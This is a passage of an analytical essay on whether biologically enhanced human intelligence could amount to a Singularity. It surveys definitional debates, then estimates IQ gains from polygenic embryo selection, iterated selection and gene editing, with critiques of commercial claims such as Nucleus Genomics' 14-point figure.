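Max More, a philosopher who commented on Vinge in the symposium, thought that the effect of superhuman minds would depend on how many were at work and how much they outperformed people. A threshold for superhuman intelligence measures only the second. If a thousand exceptional people raised a cleverer generation, and that generation did the same, each round would take more than twenty years. The Singularity Institute suggested that biologically augmented people could produce greater intelligence faster by working on an AI project. Biological enhancement would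 then have started a runaway increase in intelligence that continued in computers.

The fast emulation would live through a year in just under nine hours and a forty-year career in about two weeks. Over one calendar year it could do as much thinking as a thousand people of the same ability, with the advantage that a single mind would hold all the results. But More pointed out that a fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for them to finish. If thinking takes up 90 per cent of the time in a research project and waiting takes up the rest, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole project slightly less than ten times faster. If waiting takes up half of the time, the project goes only about twice as fast.

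The network is the hardest case to classify. Vinge's original list did not explain how anyone would know that a network had woken up. By 1998, he found it increasingly plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person. It would make decisions using the results of an enormous amount of unconscious work, like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. The director of a large laboratory with an excellent staff and good computers comes quite close to that description.

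### The case for a low threshold

Vinge's 1993 essay gives some support to counting any superhuman mind as a Singularity, however slowly it arrives, because it allowed that such minds could come from biology. Ten years earlier, in an *Omni* column quoted by Transpolitica, he had already written that "whether our work is cast in silicon or DNA" would have little effect on the ultimate results.

In his two remarks about the "essence" of the Singularity, Vinge emphasized superhumanity in one and a runaway in the other. His 1998 reply to Bostrom helps to decide between them. Bostrom had separated Vinge's concept into three claims, which he called Superintelligence, Verticality (progress so fast that its graph becomes almost vertical) and Unpredictability. Vinge answered that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He expected the Singularity to be fast, but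 apparently he would still have called it a Singularity if it turned out to be slow.

A low threshold also keeps forecasts out of the definition. Suppose genetics and medicine took two hundred years to make people as superior to us as we are to chimpanzees. Someone who had defined the Singularity as a change lasting less than a decade would have to conclude that it never happened. Bostrom raised a similar problem. If superintelligence and vertical progress both arrived but the future remained predictable, would there have been no Singularity, or would Vinge have been wrong about its nature? Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, but wanted people to answer it so they would stop talking past one another.

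Defenders of a narrower definition can reply that speed is a legitimate part of it. Meteorologists reserve the word "hurricane" for storms with sustained winds of at least 119 kilometres an hour, and this definition doesn't commit them to a view about whether a hurricane is coming. Similarly, someone can define the Singularity as sudden and then argue that it is very unlikely.

This is a fair reply, and it suggests that the danger is changing definitions in the middle of an argument. A speaker might first argue that the Singularity is almost inevitable, since one of several technologies is bound to produce a superhuman mind eventually, and then conclude that the world has only weeks between the first warning and the end of human control. The speaker has switched from defining the Singularity as a threshold to defining it as a runaway. Both claims could be true, but the arguments for a threshold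 don't support the forecast of weeks.

### Has it already happened?

The main objection to a low threshold is that the world may have crossed it long ago. In 1993 Vinge wrote that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the top score on any existing written intelligence test, but he didn't conclude that the Singularity had arrived. Groups can do still more. Hanson observed in his comment that they already understand things no single person does and manage systems too complex for one person. A large aircraft company would therefore count as a superhuman intelligence if the only requirement were to out-think every individual.

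Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, took this line of thought much further. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi (2010) wrote that the Singularity had already happened, that "we call it 'the industrial revolution'", and that it was over by the end of 1918. He introduced the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion", then listed what people expect from the Singularity and marked each item as already met.

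His list included technology that grew exponentially and made long-term forecasts fail, a disorienting change in how people lived and thought, the collapse of old limits on space and time, and people's embrace of a fusion with machines. Above all, the period had created markets and modern bureaucracies, vast, inhuman systems for processing information and controlling behaviour that constantly expanded and treated even the people within them as expendable.

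Shalizi makes a strong case under the definitions based on unpredictability and rate of change. Fabius Maximus, which quotes him with approval, gives the example of Bat Masterson, an American gunfighter and lawman. Masterson was born on a primitive farm in 1853 and died in 1921 as a sportswriter in New York, which by then had telephones, cars and electric power. There is also some case for a runaway, since manufacturers used machines to make better machines, but Shalizi didn't try to show that each improvement led to at least one more.

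Shalizi described markets and bureaucracies as ceaselessly calculating but "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". If that is right, his example lacks the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered the cause of the Singularity. It shows that a society of ordinary brains can transform the world beyond recognition, so such a transformation is not enough to identify a Singularity in Vinge's sense.

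Even the dates are open to dispute. The economist Brad DeLong, who takes up Shalizi's idea, divides the history into a first stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and a second from 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns of modern life. On DeLong's dates, Shalizi's Singularity continued for most of a century after Shalizi thought it was over. Such disagreement is roughly what one would expect about a slow change with no single central event.

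A defender of the threshold can answer that institutions are not minds. A government department may hold more knowledge than any of its officials, but it can take months to answer a letter, and it often depends on one good official for its best ideas. The Singularity Institute meant an improvement in the brain itself, which it thought had last happened about a hundred thousand years ago. Every institution since then has consisted of people with essentially the same brains.

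This answer works for genetics and brain surgery. It fits less well with another of Vinge's routes, a network of people and computers, because the network also contains ordinary brains. Nobody has offered a test that would distinguish a network that has become a superhuman intelligence from a very efficient bureaucracy.

Another answer is to raise the threshold until no existing institution can reach it. Genewein and colleagues do this by requiring an artificial superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts. This would keep the term from applying too easily, but it would also exclude the clever individual, each of the thousand people at 7 SDs and the fast emulation. Only an exceptionally good network might pass. Biology could perhaps still produce a Singularity under this definition, but only by improving a great many people or improving a few enormously.

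### The resistive term

The other objection is that the metaphor doesn't fit a slow Singularity. People chose the word because it refers to a place where something breaks down. If superhuman intelligence arrived over a century, scientists and governments could revise their models every year, and the old rules would never all fail at once. More thought that even enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or centuries, and said he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, proposed "the transcendence" because it was less likely to suggest something infinite. Vinge liked that suggestion and agreed that the hint of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of his own term.

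The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought that even a fast change would not be singular. In a comment that Michael Nielsen quoted on the mailing list, Benford wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that nothing works perfectly, so failures of power and support would interrupt any group that tried to leave the rest behind. He also expected most people to take no part. The participants would have to protect themselves from everyone else's envy and outrage, and could command physical power only by dealing with them.

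The mathematical part of this objection is easy to check. If a quantity *x* starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *x*², it becomes infinite after one unit of time. Subtracting a small resistance of 0.001*x*³ from the rate stops growth when *x* reaches 1,000, where the two terms are equal. But *x* still climbs from 10 to 500 in about a tenth of a unit of time, so the eventual levelling off would be little comfort to people living through the rise.

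The kind of resistance matters. If it is 0.1*x* instead, it grows more slowly than the force driving the growth, and *x* still becomes infinite, about 5 per cent later than without resistance. If it is 0.5*x*³, growth ends when *x* has doubled. Benford was therefore right that a suitable resistive term removes a singularity, but he gave no reason to think the real one would be large enough to prevent an upheaval. Vinge had never claimed that anything would become infinite. He disagreed mainly with Benford's last point, because he thought superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on those they had left behind.

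Nielsen doubted the objection for similar reasons. A superintelligence might find a way around the obstacles, and even if it didn't, they might only delay everyone else. He found Benford's comment more useful for showing that the timescale for an individual can differ from the timescale for a larger group. A brain implant might change one patient in an afternoon but take fifty years to reach most of the population. The first change would be abrupt and the second gradual, so a definition that refers only to "the" speed of the Singularity is ambiguous.

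Much of the metaphor can still apply to a slow change, because models can fail without all failing on the same day. Alexander Chislenko, another of the commenters, preferred to speak of a "Concept Horizon", which depends on the observer and moves as the observer does. Vinge resisted the idea when it came up on the mailing list, because a horizon suggested something that people could keep adjusting to. He gave the counterexample of a four-cell embryo becoming a child. He accepted that one could call the child an enhanced embryo, but thought the change too great for the word "horizon". But an embryo grows into a child gradually, so Vinge's own example of a change too great to be a horizon did not involve a sudden jump.

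The size of the change is a more reasonable test than an intelligence threshold or a deadline. Vinge had predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. A person somewhat cleverer than anyone before her who spent her life writing excellent poetry would pass a low threshold, but she would not change history on that scale. A population whose intelligence had slowly risen far above ours by biological means might do so over a century or two, without any runaway.

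Yudkowsky later complained that "Singularity" had once had a much narrower meaning and had since acquired "unsavory connotations", and he advised his readers to forget the word. Some researchers now use a separate name for the feedback loop, Good's "intelligence explosion". *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) applies the term to what might happen once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems. "Singularity" then doesn't have to mean the same thing, and people can ask whether biology would produce a Singularity without also asking whether it would cause an intelligence explosion.

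## How far could genetics raise human intelligence?

Vinge did not estimate how far biology could raise intelligence, but a rough estimate is now possible for genetics because some parents already use genetic predictions of IQ to choose among embryos. Selecting among ten embryos with current methods should add roughly 2 to 7 points to a child's expected IQ. A gain of 50 points would take many rounds of selection in a laboratory or hundreds of changes to one embryo's DNA, and nobody can yet do either safely in people.

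### How a polygenic score is built

People's DNA differs at millions of places, and geneticists call each version found at one of these places a variant. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly, so geneticists combine them into a single prediction called a polygenic score.

Estimates of how far genetics could raise intelligence start with a genome-wide association study, in which researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. A person can carry zero, one or two copies of a genetic variant. For each variant, the researchers fit a straight line through the test results of these three groups, after adjusting for age, sex and ancestry. The slope is the estimated effect of one copy.

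Variants that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass from parent to child together, so one that does nothing can appear to matter because its neighbour does. A statistical program therefore divides the credit among neighbours and shrinks effects that could easily be due to chance. This gives each variant a weight, *w*. To score a person, the researchers multiply each weight by the number of copies that the person carries, *x*, and add up the results:

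score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

If a score used three variants weighted 0.10, −0.05 and 0.08, someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third would score 0.15. Real scores use many more variants. *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* describes how Herasight, an American company that sells embryo predictions, combined data from several countries to weight about 7.3 million variants for each disease.

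Finally, researchers test the score on people whose data were not used to build it. They report either the correlation between the score and the trait or the square of that correlation, which is the share of the variation in the trait that the score explains. A correlation of 0.4 means that the score explains 16 per cent of the variation.

### Strangers and siblings

A couple choosing an embryo is comparing potential siblings, and a genetic score that predicts intelligence well among strangers can do worse among siblings. Suppose a variant that has no effect on intelligence is common in a region with good schools. In an association study, some of the schools' effect will appear to come from the variant. Siblings usually go to the same schools, so this false association doesn't help predict which of them will be more intelligent.

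Parents cause a similar problem when they pass on both their genes and a house full of books. People also tend to marry others like themselves, which gathers helpful variants into the same families. Someone with one of these variants is then more likely to have many others elsewhere in the genome. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* compares the way inheritance shuffles parents' variants among their children to a lottery. The resulting genetic differences between siblings are almost random, so comparing siblings is a good way to test what the variants themselves do.

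Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence*, ran this test on non-identical twins from England and Wales. In early adulthood, their score correlated 0.30 with intelligence among unrelated people but only 0.15 between twins. For height, the correlation fell only from 0.61 to 0.53. They objected to calling the lost predictive power "bias", since it helps to predict which children in a population will struggle at school. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help parents choose among their embryos.

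The highest published figures for predicting cognitive ability from DNA come from a commercial score. Its makers left siblings out of the data they used to build it, then tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database. The score's correlation with a short reasoning test was 0.41 in the population and 0.36 within families, a much smaller drop than Lin and colleagues found.

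The reasoning test has only 13 questions, and the same person's results vary considerably between sittings. After correcting for this, the company estimated that its genetic score correlates about 0.46 with underlying ability within families. The corrected figure was 0.41 among 736 pairs of American children, and about 0.45 for the two samples combined. The correction makes sense because parents care more about a child's ability than about the result of one noisy test. But the company has kept how it built the score secret, so outsiders can't verify how well it predicts ability.

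Sampling error may explain part of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues had intelligence data on only about a thousand twin pairs, and their estimate of 0.15 has a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.23. UK Biobank's volunteers also tend to be healthier and better educated than others their age, so family background may explain less of the difference between them. Neither point clearly accounts for the whole gap, and a realistic estimate of the gain from selection has to allow for both results.

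Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study's participants. Which variants are inherited together varies between populations, so a marker with no effect of its own may accompany a causal variant in Europeans but not in East Asians. In the American sample, the commercial score kept 89 per cent of its effect among Hispanic children, 66 per cent among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asians. If the same losses apply within families, an embryo choice that would gain a European couple 7 points would gain an East Asian couple about 4.

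Scores for years of education have done worse. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says that the latest score explains about 15 per cent of the variation among unrelated white Americans, 5 per cent among siblings and almost none among people of colour.

### The best of ten embryos

The gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score depends on how much the embryos differ genetically, how accurately the score ranks them and how many there are:

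gain = σ × *r* × *i*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the embryos' true genetic values, in IQ points, *r* is the correlation between the score and those values, and *i* is how many standard deviations the best of the group lies above its average.

Heritability is the share of the differences between people that genes account for. Lin and colleagues put it at about 50 per cent for general cognitive ability, based on twin studies. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, and so a variance of 225, of which genes would account for 112.5. If parents pair up at random, half of this genetic variance lies between families and half within them, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. The genetic variance among siblings is then 56.25, which corresponds to a standard deviation, σ, of 7.5 points.

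The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 7.5 points, selecting by a score that perfectly predicted the true genetic values would therefore add about 11.5 points (7.5 × 1.54). A score that correlated 0.5 with those values would add half as much, about 5.8 points.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published a table of such gains in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), using the same 7.5 points and assuming perfect prediction. The last column here halves their figures to give the gains from a score that correlates 0.5 with the genetic values.

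| Embryos | Best above average, in SDs | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 12.2 |

Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds only 7 IQ points even with a perfect genetic score, less than going from 1 to 10. Scores far above average are so rare that most of the extra embryos fall near the middle of the bell curve and won't be chosen. Ten healthy embryos is already an optimistic number for one couple, and many have fewer.

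Published sibling studies compare polygenic scores with IQ rather than with true genetic values, so the calculation is slightly different. The expected gain from choosing among ten embryos is the correlation within families multiplied by 15/√2 and by 1.54. This is about 2.4 points for the correlation of 0.15 that Lin and colleagues found, and about 7.3 points for the commercial score's 0.45.

Other estimates fall in or near this range. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated a gain of about three points, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*. In *Embryo selection*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen also estimated about three points using the best genetic score available in 2016. He put the ceiling at nine points for any score built from common variants. His three-point estimate fell to less than one after he accounted for the eggs and embryos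 that couples lose during IVF.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev calculated a smaller maximum gain from embryo selection in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. A large study of siblings found that common variants explain about 14 per cent of the differences in IQ within families. On that estimate, even a perfect score built from those variants would add only 6 IQ points when parents choose among ten embryos. He compared this with the 8 points by which a person's result typically changes when they retake a test a month later.

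Gusev's ceiling of 6 points looks too low for real ability, because it is based on noisy tests. If those tests were as unreliable as UK Biobank's, the 14 per cent would rise to about 23 per cent and the ceiling to nearly 8 points. Rare variants could raise the ceiling further. His broader argument holds up better, since a few more points would not be enough for one round of selection to produce a superhuman mind.

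A couple's actual gain also depends heavily on luck. Suppose they pick the best of ten embryos using a score that correlates 0.5 with the true genetic values, and siblings share no non-genetic influences on IQ. The chosen child would still have a lower IQ than a randomly picked sibling almost four times in ten. The *Cell* researchers found something similar when they tested height predictions in 28 real families. The child predicted to be tallest was the tallest in seven families and shorter than the family's average in five.

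Exceptional parents also can't expect a single round of embryo selection to give them a child above their own level. Part of what made them exceptional was luck, so if heritability is 0.5 and the rest of their advantage isn't passed on, two parents with IQs of 145 should expect a child with an IQ of about 122. Choosing the best of ten embryos with a perfect genetic predictor would raise the expected IQ to 134.

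### Nucleus and the 14 points

In September 2026 the New York company Nucleus Genomics introduced a set of models called Vitruvian. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced that the intelligence model could "optimize" embryos' DNA by up to 14 IQ points, according to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026). Parents would naturally take this to mean their child could expect to gain 14 points.

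The company's technical document, however, gives 14.3 points as the expected difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. The best would be only about 7.2 points above the average, which is the fair comparison because no couple would otherwise have implanted the lowest-scoring embryo on purpose. With five embryos, the difference between top and bottom falls to 10.8 points, so the best would be about 5.4 above the average.

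Nucleus's numbers are at least consistent with each other. The company reported that its model explained about 19 per cent of the cognitive variation within families, which means a correlation of about 0.44. Multiplying this by 15/√2 gives a standard deviation of 4.6 points in the embryos' predicted IQs. On average, the highest and lowest of ten draws from a bell curve are 3.08 standard deviations apart, and those of five are 2.33 apart. The expected gap between the highest and lowest predicted IQs is therefore 14.2 points for ten embryos and 10.8 for five, almost exactly what the company claims.

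The computational biologist Lior Pachter has objected, InfoVaticana reported, that the 10.8 points depend on assuming that people don't choose partners like themselves, which is false for cognitive traits. In the calculation above, the assumption enters through the √2, since siblings have half of the population's genetic variance only if couples pair up at random. If the parents' scores correlated at 0.1, the embryos would differ about 5 per cent less than assumed, and the 14.3 points would become 13.6. At 0.2, they would differ about 11 per cent less, and the figure would be 12.8. Pachter is right about the assumption, but it exaggerates the benefit much less than presenting the whole range as a gain does.

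Nucleus checked its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, but nobody has followed children born from embryos chosen with it. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, mentions an outside analysis that put the advantage over an average embryo closer to 5 points. The service costs about $6,000 on top of IVF.

Professional bodies object to selling such predictions at all. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic embryo screening had not been shown to be safe and effective enough to offer to patients, and that choosing traits such as intelligence was outside reproductive medicine. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics warned that the practice was advancing too fast given how little evidence supported it.

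On 11 September 2026 the US advertising industry's own watchdog recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It found that the company had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. The ruling also covered claims about disease risk, height and eye colour, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. Sadeghi has also rejected the charge of eugenics, saying the company only gives people information. In December Nucleus was still offering predictions of intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

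Competitors have also criticized one another. When Herasight began selling an IQ prediction in 2025, it published a series of challenges to other companies, including Nucleus. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reported that Herasight claimed a gain of 6 to 9 points for its own predictor. A correlation of 0.45 within families would give 6 points with six embryos and 9 with about twenty, so the claim is plausible for couples of European ancestry who have many embryos.

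### Several generations in the laboratory

Farmers improve animals far beyond the best of any one litter by breeding selectively over many generations. A laboratory might do the same with human cells, without waiting for each generation to grow up. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would create a batch of embryos, score them and grow stem cells from the best. They would turn these cells into eggs and sperm, fertilize eggs from one line with sperm from another, and score the new embryos. After several rounds, they would implant one embryo.

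Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing one embryo in ten would raise IQ by less than 65 points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten. They gave upper limits because returns diminish. As helpful variants become universal in a line, there is less variation to choose from. Errors build up, since each round favours embryos whose scores are mistakenly high along with those that are really better. Repeated shuffling of DNA also separates markers from the variants they stood for, so researchers would have to keep updating the score.

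Making the eggs and sperm is the main obstacle. Japanese researchers have produced healthy mice from eggs grown out of stem cells, but nobody has done the same in humans. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and made the eggs discard half of the chromosomes. About 9 per cent of the fertilized eggs developed for roughly six days, and all of these had the wrong chromosomes.

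Besides correct DNA, eggs and sperm need the right chemical marks, which control which genes are active. For some genes, a child needs the mother's copy switched on and the father's off, or the reverse. The body erases and rewrites these marks while it makes eggs and sperm. A laboratory would have to do the same correctly in every round, because mistakes can cause serious disorders, such as Prader-Willi syndrome. Cells also pick up new mutations while they grow in a dish. And if all the lines descend from a few founders, the final child may inherit two copies of a harmful variant that one founder carried without ill effect.

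Chromosome selection could achieve a large gain in fewer generations. A person has two copies of each of 23 chromosomes and passes on one of each pair at random, usually after the two have exchanged some pieces. Technicians would instead pick the better copy of each chromosome and assemble them into one genome.

A child receives 46 chromosomes, 23 from each parent. If each contributes equally to the variation among siblings, which has a standard deviation of 7.5 points, its share has a standard deviation of 7.5/√46, or about 1.1 points. Always choosing the better of a parent's two copies gains about 0.8 of that on average, so 46 choices add about 41 points with a perfect score, or about 20 with one that correlates 0.5. This is far more than the gain from choosing the best of ten whole embryos, because each chromosome is chosen separately instead of along with 45 random ones. But scientists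 can move only single chromosomes between cells, with great difficulty, and nobody has assembled a whole human genome this way.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an American researcher who advocates genetic enhancement, has estimated that selection of 10 standard deviations, measured on the polygenic score rather than on intelligence itself, could add about 50 IQ points. That is about 5 points per standard deviation, the gain expected from a score that correlates about 0.33 with IQ. His estimate is cautious compared with the commercial score's correlation of 0.45, but optimistic compared with the 0.15 that Lin and colleagues found in twins.

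The estimate relies even more on the assumption that the tenth standard deviation adds as much intelligence as the first. It also requires that the variants cause the difference in IQ, that the score stays accurate from round to round, and that the cells survive the process undamaged.

If all this holds, a couple of average intelligence could expect a child with an IQ of about 150, which one person in 2,300 reaches. Two parents at 145 could expect about 172, which perhaps one person in a million reaches. Such children would be extraordinary but still within the human range. The second couple would need a gain of 80 points or more to have a child clearly more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

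### Editing an embryo

Selection can only use variants that the parents already have. Germline editing would change the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the child could pass the changes on. The best-known tool is CRISPR, which uses a piece of RNA to guide a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the genome. Newer versions change single DNA letters without cutting both strands.

A large gain would take many edits. If 10,000 variants affected intelligence equally, and the helpful version of each had a frequency of one half, each helpful copy would have to add 0.15 IQ points to produce a genetic variance of 112.5. A gain of 50 points would then take about 330 edits. Real effects are unequal, so editors could start with the largest, but they would still have to make many edits.

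They would also need to know which variants affect intelligence, and a polygenic score doesn't identify those. Someone selecting embryos can use a marker that has no effect itself, because it is usually inherited along with the variant that matters, but changing only the marker would do nothing. For most regions of the genome linked to intelligence, researchers don't yet know which of several neighbouring variants is responsible.

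Each edit adds risk. The tool may cut in the wrong place, delete a long stretch of DNA or cause the loss of a chromosome. Editing may also succeed in only some of the embryo's cells, leaving the child with a mixture of edited and unedited cells. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of a serious error, only about one embryo in twenty would come through 300 edits unharmed. At 0.1 per cent, about three in four would. Researchers could edit stem cells first and keep only the clean ones, but they would again face the problem of turning stem cells into a healthy embryo. Even Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight expects editing many genes at once to be "quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

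The first known gene-edited children were born in China in 2018. The scientist He Jiankui had tried to make twin girls resistant to HIV by disabling one gene. The edits did not match the natural variant he meant to copy, and at least one girl seemed to have a mixture of edited and unedited cells. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

In 2025 several American start-ups revived work on embryo editing. Preventive, founded by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, raised about $30 million to study whether it could be safe. Manhattan Genomics, co-founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, had similar plans. Both said they wanted to prevent inherited disease, which may require correcting only one gene. Success would improve the editing tools but would not identify more of the variants that affect intelligence.

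The law restricts editing embryos much more than selecting them. In the United States, no federal law stops parents from choosing an embryo by its predicted IQ, and an opinion piece in Live Science (2026) called the lack of regulation troubling. British clinics may test embryos only for approved serious conditions. Since 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a deliberately modified embryo. Britain also forbids starting such a pregnancy. A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it.

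### Algernon's law

An older objection applies to every biological method. If a simple change could make brains much better without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already, so any easy, large improvement is likely to have a hidden drawback. Yudkowsky called this Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence doesn't last.

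Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg described three ways around it in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). One is that conditions have changed. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious burden when food was scarce but is trivial now. Caesarean sections also relax the limit the birth canal sets on the size of a baby's head.

Second, people want things that natural selection doesn't favour. It favours traits that lead to more descendants, and a talent for mathematics may not be one of them. In Iceland, genetic variants linked to longer education became slightly rarer during the twentieth century, because people who carried them had fewer children.

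The third is that evolution is limited in what it can do. It can't reach an improvement that takes several steps if the first step is harmful, and it removes slightly damaging mutations so slowly that everyone carries many of them. A person with unusually few would be an improvement that had never existed before, although each of the gene variants involved had already survived selection.

The law is therefore a stronger objection to a single powerful gene or drug than to a polygenic score. If one common variant added 20 points without a drawback, it would be strange for half the population to lack it. A variant that adds a tenth of a point has so little effect on survival that chance can keep it from spreading, and its side effects may be equally small.

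The makers of the commercial score looked for such side effects in American children and found few. Children with higher scores had slightly fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and showed no increase in autistic traits. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary differences between people, but it is little evidence about someone with hundreds more of the variants than anybody has had before.

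Gusev pointed to a stranger result in UK Biobank, where the effects of variants on a person's own intelligence correlated at −0.59 with the apparent effects of the same variants in the parents. He doubted that the genes really work in opposite directions and thought an unexplained distortion in the studies was more likely. Either way, the score may not measure what is needed for embryo selection, and repeated selection would magnify any such error.

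### Will the effects keep adding up?

A polygenic score assumes that a helpful variant adds the same amount however many others a person has. In the example with 10,000 variants, an average person lacks 10,000 helpful copies worth 0.15 points each. On that assumption, adding them all would raise IQ by 1,500 points, or 100 standard deviations. The physicist Stephen Hsu used similar arithmetic in 2014 to suggest that humans with IQs above 1,000 were possible. An IQ of 1,000, like an IQ of 400, has no settled meaning.

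Within the normal range, simply adding up the effects of genetic variants works well. Lin and colleagues looked for a bend in the relationship between polygenic scores and cognitive ability, and found none. But they had fewer than 7,000 unrelated people, and even the most extreme person in a sample that size would be expected to lie only about 4 standard deviations from the average. The relationship may still bend before 10 standard deviations.

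The benefits of variants would probably stop adding up when many are combined. Variants that speed up the growth of connections between neurons might each help alone but cause epilepsy together. Better memory might also help little once another part of the brain limited performance. A study of ordinary people could not detect these interactions because almost nobody has the relevant combination of variants.

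Experiments on plants and animals show that selection can push a trait far beyond its original range. Researchers at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for oil content in 1896. After about a hundred generations, oil had risen from around 5 per cent of the kernel to around 20 per cent, many standard deviations above anything in the first crop. On the same feed, chickens of a 2005 commercial breed weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as chickens of a 1957 breed.

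These results are evidence against a natural limit just above the best existing individuals, but breeding also harmed the chickens. Modern meat breeds suffer from weak legs and heart failure, and farmers have to restrict the food of breeding birds to keep them healthy and fertile. Breeders discovered such problems by watching each generation grow up, and could correct for some of them in the next.

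Iterated embryo selection would skip that check, since the intermediate generations would never become people. Cautious scientists might stop after a gain of 10 or 15 points and wait for the children to reach adulthood before going further. They would learn whether the predictions still held, but each check would take about twenty years, and the method would lose most of the speed that makes it attractive.

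## What would follow from a generation of much cleverer people?

Good's intelligence explosion requires a mind that can design a better one, and people could in principle do this. Geneticists slightly cleverer than today's might find better ways to raise intelligence, and the children who benefited might grow up to find better ways still. But each round would have to wait for children to grow up, so the explosion would be extremely slow. A generation of much cleverer people could still change a great deal, including how safely the world develops AI.

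### Pearce's "Biointelligence Explosion"

The British philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, thinks biology could produce an intelligence explosion. But in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) agreed that choosing children's genes would be too slow to cause one. The gains would build up "over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", which he called a momentous change but not a "BioSingularity".

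His explosion depends on adults editing their own genes. Someone who became cleverer this way could use the extra ability to choose the next edit, without waiting for a child to grow up. He expected "biohackers" to begin with single genes later this century, move on to clusters and eventually change hundreds. They would grow extra neurons from stem cells, and might reshape the skull to fit a larger brain. He thought drugs could not start such a loop because their effects wear off, whereas genetic changes accumulate. Most biohackers would not need to understand the genome, just as most computer users do not need to understand machine code. Editing software would do the detailed work, and specialized AI would help to simulate changes before anyone tried them.

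Pearce acknowledged that a proper trial in humans would take decades and that ethics committees would probably reject most proposals. He expected biohackers to go ahead without permission, and some of them to come to harm. He cited mice to which scientists had added extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the change might try to offset the added sensitivity with a second edit, but that could have its own side effects, and there would soon be too many possible interactions to check.

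Biohackers would also struggle to find out which edits worked. If an edit raised IQ by 2 points, someone experimenting alone could not detect the gain, because a person's score usually changes by much more than that from one test to the next. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Biohackers who avoid the ethics committees save time, but unless they organize large trials of their own, they get no feedback to guide the next edit.

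Good enough simulations would solve this problem, but they would have to predict how hundreds of genetic changes affect a living brain, which nobody can do now. An AI system that could do this could probably do much other research too, so the explosion might come more from AI than from biology. Pearce would not have minded much, since he expected people and AI to merge rather than compete. He also acknowledged that software is easy to copy, edit, test and debug. Biohackers could copy the instructions for a successful edit, but they would still have to treat each brain separately.

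Pearce wrote that genetic rewrites would grow exponentially, starting almost unnoticeably and then exploding. Even if he is right about the number of edits, intelligence might not grow at the same rate, because people might gain less from each new edit.

### A century for 28 points

The slower loop, through children, is easier to quantify. Suppose a group of parents use embryo selection to add 7 points to their children's average IQ, which is near the top of the range for current methods. Each later generation does the same at age 25. The fourth generation of selected children would reach 25 a century after the first selection, with an average IQ of 128.

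| Years after the first selection | Group's average IQ | Share of the group above 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unselected adults) | 100 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 25 | 107 | 1 in 4,900 |
| 50 | 114 | 1 in 920 |
| 75 | 121 | 1 in 215 |
| 100 | 128 | 1 in 61 |

These figures assume that the genetic effects keep adding up, that the spread of scores stays the same, and that people in the group have children only with one another. If everyone in the group instead chose a partner from outside it, the second generation would be only 10.5 points ahead (half of 7, plus another 7), because a child inherits half of each parent's genetic advantage. The third would be about 12 points ahead, and the advantage would never exceed 14.

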